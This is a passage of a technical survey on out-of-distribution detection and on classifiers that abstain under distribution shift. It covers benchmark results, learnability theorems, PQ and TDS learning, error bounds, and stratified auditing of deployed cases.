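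Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest miss rate on these images was 64.4%. Miss rates were much lower on other collections. With the strong classifier from the AUROC comparison, the best detector missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO, a hand-checked collection of new classes. These figures are optimistic because a developer has to choose a detector before knowing which inputs will arrive. The 64.4% is probably pessimistic for new classes in general, since every image in that collection had fooled human annotators.

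Researchers call OOD inputs "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they don't, but the dividing line is a matter of judgement. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead used distances calculated with a separate image-and-text model. By this measure, a set of photographed house numbers is at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

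Far inputs can be harder to catch than near ones. *AOE* (2026) reports that MSP missed 48% of near inputs and 32% of far ones with a network trained on CIFAR-10. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it missed 55% of near inputs and 59% of far ones.

Benchmark errors can also make a detector seem worse than it is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* notes that several popular OOD collections include images of familiar classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set contained a class that the network had been trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326, much worse than guessing, to 0.911.

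A detector should clearly flag new classes, but it is often unclear which changes in appearance it should flag. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% after the first step, 55.2% after the second and 37.9% after the third, but nothing in the images determines at which step they become OOD.

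### The best detector depends on the classifier

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared many detectors on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and a larger transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives their F1 scores for the four scores that use a classifier. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. (The collections differ in size, so only figures in the same column are comparable.)

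| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.4 | 57.0 | 70.6 | 79.1 |
| Energy | 66.6 | 57.4 | 66.9 | 76.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 56.2 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 67.1 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

The Mahalanobis score was last by a wide margin on the first network and second only to MSP on the other. MSP, the oldest and simplest of the four, was best or nearly best in every column. MSP has an advantage here because F1 also rewards a detector for rejecting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

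The two networks differ in design, size and training data, so the table can't show which of these matters. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training method by using 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD collections. The kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone.

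No detector was best for every network. Several of the strongest, including ReAct and SCALE, had their best or nearly their best results on the standard network on which researchers usually develop detectors. These methods adjust the network's internal activations before calculating a score, and newer ways of training change those activations. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly.

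Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking also changes with how far the OOD inputs are from the training data. For their convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores on near inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better on far ones. For transformers, scores that measure how much of an input's features is lost in compression were often the best. On industrial photographs with a uniform background, *ICONIC-444* (2026) found consistently low miss rates for methods that use layers before the output, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores.

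Developers would like to know which detector suits their classifier without collecting OOD inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict this from how tightly each class's features cluster and how they line up with the classifier's weights. They fitted a predictor to one family of convolutional networks and used it to shortlist about eight detectors for each network in another family. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet models and on transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predictor's.

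### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog example appeared earlier, argue that switching between these scores would not fix the problem. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to give, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure whether an input produces unusual features. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from another distribution.

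Their simplest experiment used a network trained only on planes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they added images of dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the three trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that would do so, and it represented dogs much like cats.

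To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on the networks' features for images labelled as familiar or OOD. No real detector has this help. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate new images of the two kinds. They call its remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might separate images that a linear one can't, but the error is good evidence that the features lack some of the necessary information. With features from a much larger network trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error was still more than 5%.

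Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of OOD input and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for each OOD collection, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose the directions, and directions that suited one collection made detection worse on others.

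*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a similar result for models that classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. Such a model can flag a picture as unfamiliar if it matches the name of a class outside the familiar set better than any familiar name. The average miss rate over eight models was 58.6% when a language model supplied names of close relatives of the familiar classes, and 13.8% when the true names of the new classes were used. Most of the information needed to catch these pictures was therefore available, but using it required knowing the new classes' names in advance.

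A classifier's uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose even though the photographs are familiar. MSP and similar scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as about familiar images. Over 14 models, scores based on logits had an average miss rate above 60%.

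A generative model might seem to avoid the problem, since it estimates the probability of the input itself. Li and colleagues show why this isn't enough with an example in one dimension. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it has to treat them alike. Yet OOD inputs are about seven times as likely as familiar ones to be near 2, while familiar inputs are about 400 times as likely to be near −2. What matters is the ratio

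$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}$$

and the model supplies only the denominator. Ranking inputs by density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs will appear.

Popular remedies have the same difficulty. One is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another remedy, training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outliers, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance.

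This is consistent with the low miss rates on distinctive inputs such as the plant photographs. The scores often work when OOD inputs happen to produce unusual features or low confidence. The argument is that nothing in the training makes OOD inputs produce either, so success on one collection is weak evidence that the scores will work on another.

### When detection can succeed in theory

Two recent papers study whether any method could do better using only familiar data. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of deployed inputs are OOD. A detector's error is

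$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar inputs that it flags and $R_{\text{out}}$ is its miss rate. A method succeeds if its error approaches the lowest possible as familiar data accumulate, for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions that we consider possible.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detection method can succeed if any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible. When the two distributions overlap, some inputs could come from either. Whether a detector should flag such an input depends on how often each distribution produces it, and familiar data reveal only how often the familiar distribution does.

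Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no detection method can succeed in general, even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap. To see why, suppose the inputs are numbers, and all the familiar ones in the sample lie between 0 and 1. Every number in that range might be familiar, or the familiar inputs might be a huge but finite set of numbers, with everything in between OOD. No finite sample can rule out either case. A detector that accepts the numbers in between fails in the second case, and one that flags them fails in the first.

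Garov and Chaudhuri also identify restrictions that make success possible:

| Assumption about familiar and OOD inputs | Does some method succeed with enough familiar data? | Can we know in advance how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density that is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
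| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs form a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Not with two or more features | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

The method for the second row is nearly the same as nearest-neighbour detection. It accepts an input only if a training case lies within $\tau$ of it. Since every OOD input is more than $\tau$ from every familiar input, the method flags every OOD input. At first it also flags many familiar inputs, but their share falls as training cases are added. With many features, this can take an impractical amount of data. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals produces ten billion cells, and in the worst case familiar inputs are spread over all of them.

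The gap $\tau$ is an assumption about unseen inputs, so familiar data can't confirm it. Whether it holds can also depend on how the inputs are represented. Photographs of dogs and cats differ, but their features largely overlapped in the network trained only on planes, cats and trucks. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any single detector to work everywhere, which agrees with the benchmark results.

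### Novelty and error

Even a perfect OOD detector would flag some correct answers and pass some wrong ones. Suppose the classifier in the running example has an error rate of 1% in tested conditions and 30% in untested ones, like the worst of the held-out conditions. A perfect detector would divide 10,000 deployed cases as follows:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested condition, accepted | 8,910 | 90 |
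| Untested condition, flagged | 700 | 300 |

The detector flags the 700 novel inputs that the classifier handled correctly, which someone then has to review needlessly, and misses the 90 familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. If the error rate in the untested conditions were 4.8%, the average for the held-out conditions, the detector would flag 952 correct answers to catch 48 mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a detector should flag probable errors instead of novelty. They paired two networks with 27 OOD sets and calculated what a perfect OOD detector would do on each. When the OOD inputs were new classes, the detector would miss more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in most tests, and the missed mistakes were all on familiar images. The share depends on how many familiar and OOD images a test contains. When the OOD inputs were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered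 images, the detector would miss a larger share and also reject many correct answers. After the first step of brightening, for instance, it would reject every image, although the network classified about 80% of them correctly.

This is a good reply to some of Li and colleagues' evidence. In one of their tests, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and detectors failed to flag over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so if the model answered those examples correctly, passing them was the right decision. Li and colleagues partly agree. They say that when inputs change only mildly in appearance, a classifier that still labels them correctly is often preferable to a detector that flags them.

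A score that detects new kinds of images well can be useless for detecting errors. On familiar images, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 84.8%. GRAM, which compares statistics from many of the network's layers, scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. When the task was to separate new images from familiar ones, GRAM had an AUROC of 89.7% whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar images correctly. MSP's AUROC fell from 90.7% with correctly classified familiar images to 67.7% with misclassified ones, because MSP gives low scores to difficult familiar images as well as to new ones.

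A system can use two scores, each with its own threshold. When Li, Sha and colleagues combined MSP with a second score on CIFAR-100, F1 rose from 57.0 to as much as 59.2 on far inputs, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 on near ones. They chose the best thresholds on the test data, so adding a score could not make the result worse. In a more realistic trial, they chose both thresholds using one kind of OOD image and tested them on another. F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best possible thresholds.

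The reply by Guérin and colleagues is strongest for changes in appearance, where a correct answer exists and the classifier may well give it. For new classes, every answer is wrong, so catching novelty and catching errors differ only on familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The reply is weakest for someone who needs a bound, because an untested condition has no labels to show whether mistakes still come with low confidence. They may not, as with the networks that confidently classified blond men as "not blond". Guérin and colleagues say that it is easy to measure how well a detector finds errors because labelled datasets are available, but that is true only in tested conditions.

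To apply the 1.7% bound, we need to know whether a case comes from a tested condition, whether or not the classifier gets it right. If every scan is labeled with its hospital, or every photograph with its camera, we can identify cases from untested conditions without error by checking the label against a list of tested ones. We need a detector only when nobody records the condition, as with the source of a piece of text, or when something changes within a tested condition, such as a scanner drifting out of adjustment.

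## Error bounds for a classifier that may abstain

Suppose nobody records which condition each deployed case comes from, so the developers in the running example have to rely on an OOD detector. Flagged cases go to a person, and the classifier answers the rest, called the accepted cases. The developers want to bound the classifier's error on the accepted cases.

### From the detector's error rates to a bound

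Let $b$ be the bound on the error in tested conditions and $u$ the share of deployed cases that come from untested ones. The detector flags a share $f$ of the cases from tested conditions and has a miss rate of $m$ on the others. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong about every case that the detector misses, and every familiar case that the detector flags is one the classifier would have got right. The error among accepted cases is then at most

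$$\frac{(1-u)\,b+u\,m}{(1-u)(1-f)+u\,m}$$

For example, a detector might flag 5% of cases from tested conditions and miss 20% of cases from untested ones. If 9,000 of 10,000 deployed cases come from tested conditions, the detector passes 8,550 of them, and up to 153 of those are errors. It also passes 200 of the 1,000 cases from untested conditions, and the classifier may be wrong about all 200. At most 353 of the 8,750 accepted cases are therefore errors, or 4.0%, compared with up to 11.5% without a detector.

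| Miss rate | Accepted cases | Errors at worst | Bound on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,550 | 153 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 8,750 | 353 | 4.0% |
| 65% | 9,200 | 803 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 9,550 | 1,153 | 12.1% |

A detector that misses every unfamiliar case gives a slightly worse bound than no detector, because it still removes 450 familiar cases that the classifier might have got right. The detector lowers the bound if its miss rate is below about 94%, but getting the bound under 2% requires a miss rate under 1.8%.

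The assumption about flagged familiar cases is often too pessimistic, and developers can replace it with a measurement on the validation set. Suppose they run the detector on their 1,000 validation cases, with a threshold set on other data, and it accepts 950 cases, of which the classifier gets 6 wrong. The exact bound for accepted cases from tested conditions is then 1.2%, and the overall bound falls from 4.0% to 3.5%. Further work on familiar cases can't lower the overall bound much, because the 200 missed cases account for 2.3 percentage points of it.

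### Where the miss rate comes from

Developers normally measure the miss rate on OOD examples they chose, just as they chose their ten validation conditions. If the detector misses 40 of 200 such examples, the 95% bound on its miss rate for examples of that kind is about 25%, and the bound on accepted cases becomes 4.6%. But an untested condition may produce inputs of a different kind, and the detector might flag all or none of those, whatever its results on the chosen examples. Without an assumption that links the two kinds, the only safe value for the miss rate is 100%. A second detector to catch what the first misses doesn't help, because its miss rate is unknown too.

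The choice of examples can change the bound substantially. On two of their image collections, Rozumnyi and colleagues found lowest miss rates of 1.2% and 65.0%. In the running example, these rates would give bounds of 1.9% and 8.7%.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, report a more extreme case. They trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, to recognise eight handwritten lower-case letters, then tested it on two sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. When the other half was capitals, the error rate was 0.81%. When it was thousands of near-copies of a few misread letters, the error rate was 76.78%. The second figure can't be an average over the whole set, because half the set was ordinary letters, which the network almost never got wrong. Someone who had tested SelectiveNet only on the set with capitals would have had no warning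 of the higher error rate.

The miss rate is easier to measure than the error rate because it doesn't require correct labels. Someone can trace the origin of 1,000 randomly drawn deployed cases and count how many of the cases from untested conditions the detector failed to flag. This gives a valid bound on the miss rate for the current mix of untested conditions, but not for conditions that appear later.

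### Abstaining where the density ratio is high

We can avoid chosen OOD examples altogether if we know how often each input occurs in source and target. The classifier abstains wherever the density ratio, $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, exceeds some number $R$. On the inputs it accepts, the ratio is at most $R$, so the earlier bound for a limited ratio applies to them. Under covariate shift,

$$\Pr_T(\text{accepted and wrong})\le R\;\mathrm{err}_S$$

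The rule also can't reject much of the source. Each rejected input is more than $R$ times as common in the target as in the source, and the target probabilities add up to at most 1, so

$$\Pr_S(\text{rejected})\le\frac1R$$

Raising $R$ therefore means fewer source cases are rejected but allows more errors in the target. With a source error of 1.7%, an $R$ of about 7.7 puts both limits near 13%. The two limits always meet at the square root of the source error, so getting both down to 1% would require a source error of 0.01%. Proving a source error that low would take about 30,000 validation cases with no mistakes.

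The 13% limit is higher than the 11.5% limit that required no abstention, but it holds for any untested share, even if every deployed case comes from a new condition. It is also a worst case. If the untested conditions produce only inputs that never occur in the tested ones, setting $R$ to 1 rejects all of those inputs and no source cases, and at most 1.5% of deployed cases are both accepted and wrong.

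The 13% limit is a share of all deployed cases, not just accepted ones. If the classifier accepts only a quarter of cases, it could be wrong on up to 52% of those accepted cases without exceeding the limit. The guarantees below use the same measure, so dividing them by the acceptance rate gives the error among accepted cases.

AI alignment researchers have proposed a less strict version of this rule, called conservative classifiers. The system answers an input above the limit with probability $R/w(x)$ instead of always rejecting it. With $R=5$, it would answer an input that is 20 times as common in deployment as in validation a quarter of the time. The error bound stays the same and the system rejects fewer cases, although it is odd to decide at random whether to trust an answer about an unfamiliar input.

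Both versions need the ratio, and Goldwasser and colleagues show why samples are generally not enough to estimate it. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs, and the source and target are either both spread evenly over all of them or each spread over a different half. Until the samples contain roughly $\sqrt N$ inputs, they will probably include no repeats in either case, so the two cases look the same. With a trillion possible inputs, telling them apart takes about a million samples, and there are vastly more than a trillion possible photographs.

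### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues get around the unknown ratio by assuming that the correct labels follow one rule, the same in source and target, and that this rule belongs to a known family, such as all linear classifiers. They call their model PQ learning, after their letters for the source ($P$) and the target ($Q$). The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these must hold:

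- At most a share $\epsilon$ of target cases are accepted and wrong.
- The learner rejects at most a share $\epsilon$ of source cases.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier on the source. It then looks for another member of the family that agrees with this classifier on every training case but disagrees with it on many target inputs. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until the largest disagreement it can find covers only a small share of the target inputs.

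This works because the correct rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were still wrong about many accepted target inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it there while agreeing on the training cases, and the search would not have stopped. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic plays a similar role, but to get their bound they must assume that the true labels are no worse than the critic's. Here the assumption about the family already guarantees this.

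The guarantee depends on the family's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible pattern of labels. For linear classifiers with nine features, $d$ is 10. With $n$ labelled source cases and $n$ unlabelled target inputs, Rejectron rejects at most $\epsilon^*$ of the source and errs on at most $2\epsilon^*$ of the target, where

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

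For $d=10$, 95% confidence and 100,000 cases of each kind, this gives an error of at most 20% and a source rejection rate of at most 10%. Reducing these bounds to 2% and 1% takes about 14 million cases of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than Rejectron for every family and every pair of distributions.

Putting a price on abstention gives better figures. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for each error and a smaller amount $\alpha$ for each abstention. Their method chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the highest cost that any rule consistent with the training data could cause. The average cost per case is at most

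$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(S,T)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

where the total variation distance here compares inputs only. If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error and the distance is 0.1, the cost with the same 100,000 cases is at most 1.4% of the cost of an error. The method can save so much because it no longer has to keep the source rejection rate low. However, the limit applies to the average over repeated samples, and Kalai and Kanade prove that one holding with high confidence for a single sample needs a larger extra term.

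### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* uses a less demanding model, known as TDS learning. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning but accepts or rejects the target as a whole. With high probability, it must accept if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, and if it accepts, it must supply a classifier whose target error is at most $\epsilon$. It may reject any target that differs from the source at all.

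A TDS learner would be a poor choice for the running example. It could refuse all 10,000 deployed cases because 1,000 come from untested conditions, while a PQ learner can reject most of those 1,000 and answer most of the other 9,000.

TDS learning was attractive for its speed. Rejectron must repeatedly find the member of a family that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled cases, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple families. One TDS method avoids this by calculating the target average of each feature, and of each product of up to $k$ features, and accepting only if all of them are close to the source averages. For some families, the correct rule lies between two polynomials that are nearly equal on the source. If the averages match, the polynomials are nearly equal on the target too, so the rule can't behave very differently there.

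The method covers linear classifiers, intersections of several of them, decision trees and small logical formulas. But the source inputs must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve or random bits. The number of averages also grows quickly with the number of features. Products of up to three features require about 1,770 averages for 20 features and 168 million for 1,000.

### Results from 2026

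Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that deciding whether to abstain on a whole test set is not much easier than deciding for each input, at least when the source distribution can be anything. They turn any TDS learner, which accepts or rejects the whole set, into a PQ learner, which can abstain on individual inputs, with only a moderate increase in running time.

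If the TDS learner accepts the target, the PQ learner can accept every input. A rejection means that the TDS learner has detected a difference between the source and a sample of, say, 1,000 target inputs. If the inputs in a source sample are replaced with target inputs one at a time, the learner's chance of accepting drops by the end, so at least one of the 1,000 replacements must cause a thousandth of the drop or more. That replacement gives a test that can tell a single target input from a single source input slightly better than chance. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. They use the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts, and abstain in regions that contain almost only target inputs. The remaining regions contain so few target inputs that errors there barely affect the error rate on the target.

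The other direction was already known, so the two models are equally hard. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) had shown that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, in which a learner must avoid almost all false positives even when the labels are noisy, so TDS learning is too. PQ learning is related to reliable learning because a PQ learner has to pick out target inputs without rejecting source inputs by mistake. Reliable learning appears to be intractable even for linear classifiers. A fast TDS method for them would also give a fast way to learn rules that combine many linear conditions, and Klivans and colleagues describe even the case of two conditions as a long-standing open question. The difficulty remains when a clear gap separates the two classes. It concerns computing time rather than data, and it doesn't rule out fast methods for particular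 source distributions.

Klivans and colleagues also found that PQ learning of linear classifiers becomes fast if the learner can ask for the correct label of any input it likes before it sees the target. In the simplest case, the algorithm asks for the labels of random points, flips the sign of each point with a negative label, and averages them all. The result estimates the direction that separates the classes. The classifier then answers only for inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty about the direction can't change the label.

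This approach requires a large number of labels. For ten features, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10.6 million. That is an overestimate, and tens of thousands might be enough, but a worse problem is that the labels are needed for arbitrary points. A radiologist can label a scan from a new hospital, but not a random combination of pixel values that doesn't look like anything.

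*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the restriction on the source distribution and needs no such questions. Its method takes a trained two-class classifier and, separately for the inputs assigned to each class, looks for a polynomial of the features that is much larger on average on the accepted target inputs than on the source. If it finds one, then above some threshold of the polynomial's value, target inputs are more than $R$ times as common as source inputs. The method rejects every input above that threshold and searches again. Each round rejects a share of the target at least $R$ times as large as the share of the source, so the method rejects at most about $1/R$ of the source in total.

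The factor $R$ is needed because requiring equal averages would be too strict. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, target inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 for positive numbers. It then outputs 1 on half of the source and all of the target. Every target input lies within the source range, yet no filter could make these two fractions equal without rejecting much of the source.

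Let $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_T$ be the source and target errors of the rule in the family that does best on both combined. The method guarantees that

$$\Pr_T(\text{accepted and wrong})\le\lambda_T+R\,(\lambda_S+\mathrm{err}_S)+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ shrinks with more data and computing time. If some rule in the family is right everywhere, this is the limit from the density-ratio rule plus $\epsilon$, even though nobody knows the ratio. With $R=7.7$ and a source error of 1.7%, it is again about 13%. If the best rule is wrong on 0.5% of cases in each distribution, it rises to 17.4%.

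### How much the guarantees depend on the family of rules

PQ learning is consistent with the earlier argument from two worlds with the same validation result. If the family contains rules for both worlds, the learner rejects the untested cases because the rules disagree on them. If the family contains only the favourable rule, the learner accepts those cases, and the guarantee depends on whether it was right to leave the other rule out.

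In the earlier example of four-digit binary numbers, Rejectron correctly rejects all eight unseen numbers if the family contains the rules "always 0" and "the first digit". In the earlier alternating-points example, the thresholds that fit the source disagree on at most one target point, so Rejectron accepts nearly every point, and nearly every answer is wrong. The assumption that the family contains the correct rule is false here, but nothing in the source labels or the unlabelled inputs reveals this.

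A larger family is more likely to include the correct rule, but it also produces more disagreement and therefore more rejections. Small departures from the assumption can also lead to more errors or rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues construct cases where the best rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of the source and no method can keep the sum of target errors and source rejections below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ on average. If $\eta$ is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%. The guarantee doesn't apply under concept shift.

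### How much a classifier may reject in deployment

All the limits on rejection concern source cases. For deployment, the most that Goldwasser and colleagues can promise in general is

$$\Pr_T(\text{rejected})\le\Pr_S(\text{rejected})+\mathrm{TV}(S,T)$$

For scans from a new machine, this limit can be close to 100%, so the classifier may reject them all. No method can guarantee otherwise, because we may know nothing about the correct labels of inputs that never occur in the source.

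Another of their examples shows that the limit can be far too pessimistic. A classifier is trained on 100 species of mushroom in equal numbers and then deployed on ten species, nine of them familiar from training. The total variation distance is 0.91, but abstaining on the one new species rejects only 10% of cases. This works because each familiar species is only ten times as common in deployment as in training.

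Harmless differences between old and new inputs can cause needless rejections. If every input carries a timestamp, all new inputs can be recognised as new, so a density-ratio rule rejects them all. The later business orders in Lee's study were almost as easy to recognise, so such a rule would have rejected nearly all of them, even for the sales-office task, where the shift did little harm. A learner restricted to a family of rules can do better, because it ignores differences that don't make the surviving rules disagree.

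*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) meets the same difficulty in extending PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The learner sees an expert's actions in one environment but only the situations the expert passes through in another. It learns a policy and a rule for when to stop. A policy that always stops is safe but useless, so the paper also requires that the learned policy rarely stop in the training environment. The policy may still stop almost at once in the new environment.

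A classifier can also abstain more often on some groups of people than on others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as classifying faces when the training data contain few people with dark skin, because abstaining mostly on one group can also do harm. They would prefer that developers collect more varied data or not use machine learning for the task.

Developers can measure the rejection rate without labels, in validation and in deployment. If the classifier rejects 95% of deployed cases, they will know within a day. But they need labels to measure its error rate on the other 5%, and a guarantee that at most 2% of all cases are accepted and wrong would allow that rate to be as high as 40%.

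### Deep networks

Most of these theorems are of little use for the classifiers that people deploy. A network with millions of weights can easily have a VC dimension $d$ of a million or more. When $d$ is a million, both of Rejectron's limits exceed 100% unless there are more than 150 million labelled cases. The algorithms can still run with a neural network in place of the exact search for the best rule, but Kalai and Kanade acknowledge in their work on the cost of abstaining that such substitutions carry no theoretical guarantee.

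In their experiments with letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used the simplest form of the idea, training a second classifier to tell deployed letters from training letters and rejecting those that clearly looked deployed. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and source rejections low on the capitals and on the near-copies, where SelectiveNet had failed. Because the second classifier had seen the unlabelled test letters, it could learn that thousands of them were almost identical. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, covering eight letters and two artificial shifts, and someone without test labels couldn't have checked which thresholds were suitable.

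Chow filtering comes closest to covering a deployed network, since its guarantee puts no restriction on the classifier. It does assume that the correct labels nearly follow a simple rule based on the input features, and that the source inputs don't have very heavy tails. Both assumptions might be reasonable for a few dozen blood measurements, but there is little reason to expect a simple rule for identifying tumours from raw pixels, and the number of polynomials to search would be enormous. Developers could apply the filter to a network's features instead of its pixels, but they would have to assume that a simple rule based on those features gives the right label in a hospital where the network has never been used.

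## Labelling deployed cases and deciding whether to rely on the classifier

Labelled cases from deployment can replace most of the assumptions that the earlier bounds needed. The developers draw deployed cases at random, have someone label them, and count the classifier's errors. Untested conditions tend to appear in this sample in proportion to how often they occur in deployment, so the exact binomial bound applies to the error rate across the whole deployment.

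Suppose the developers in the running example label 1,000 random deployed cases and find 14 errors. This lowers the bound on the error rate in deployment from 11.5% to 2.2%, with 95% confidence. About 100 of these cases come from conditions that the original validation set lacked. If 5 of the 14 errors are among them, the bound for those conditions is still 10.2%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 error-free cases from those conditions, so the developers would have to label about 3,000 random deployed cases.

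The developers should fix the size of the audit in advance, because a team that finds an error and keeps labelling until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing an audit of 299 cases that allows no errors. If the developers plan for 473 cases and allow one error, the bound is still 1% and the chance of failing drops to 8%. The labellers also shouldn't see the classifier's answers, which could sway them.

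### Flagged and unflagged cases

When an OOD detector sends flagged cases to a person, auditing only those cases requires no extra labelling, but it can miss most of the classifier's errors. Take the earlier detector, which flags 5% of cases from tested conditions and misses 20% of cases from untested ones. If 1,000 of every 10,000 deployed cases come from untested conditions, it flags 1,250 cases in total. If the classifier's error rate is 1% in tested conditions and 5% in untested ones, it makes 140 errors, and the reviewers see about 45 of them. The other 95 or so are among the 8,750 unflagged cases. If the classifier were wrong about all 200 cases from untested conditions that the detector missed, there would be about 285 unflagged errors, and the reviewers would still see only 45.

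The remedy is stratified sampling, the method that Neyman recommended, with separate random draws from the flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose the developers label 200 flagged cases and find 7 errors, and label 800 unflagged cases and find 9. They then weight each error rate by the group's share of deployment:

$$0.125\times\frac{7}{200}+0.875\times\frac{9}{800}\approx1.4\%$$

Pooling the 16 errors would give an error rate of 1.6%, which is too high because flagged cases make up a fifth of the sample but only an eighth of deployed cases.

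The 800 unflagged cases also give a bound of 2.0% on the error among accepted cases, half the 4.0% bound from the detector's assumed miss rate. For the whole deployment, bounding each group's error with 97.5% confidence and weighting the results gives 2.7%. A plain random sample is simpler and gave a tighter bound here, 2.2%, so stratifying is mainly useful for learning about each group.

### When labels are late, selective or too few

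Some labels arrive years late or never. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients whose scans the classifier flags as suspicious, it soon learns about false positives, but a missed cancer may go undetected until the patient has symptoms. The labelled cases are then not a random sample of deployed cases, however many there are. The hospital could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the scans that the classifier did not flag, although the radiologists may miss some of the same tumours the classifier did.

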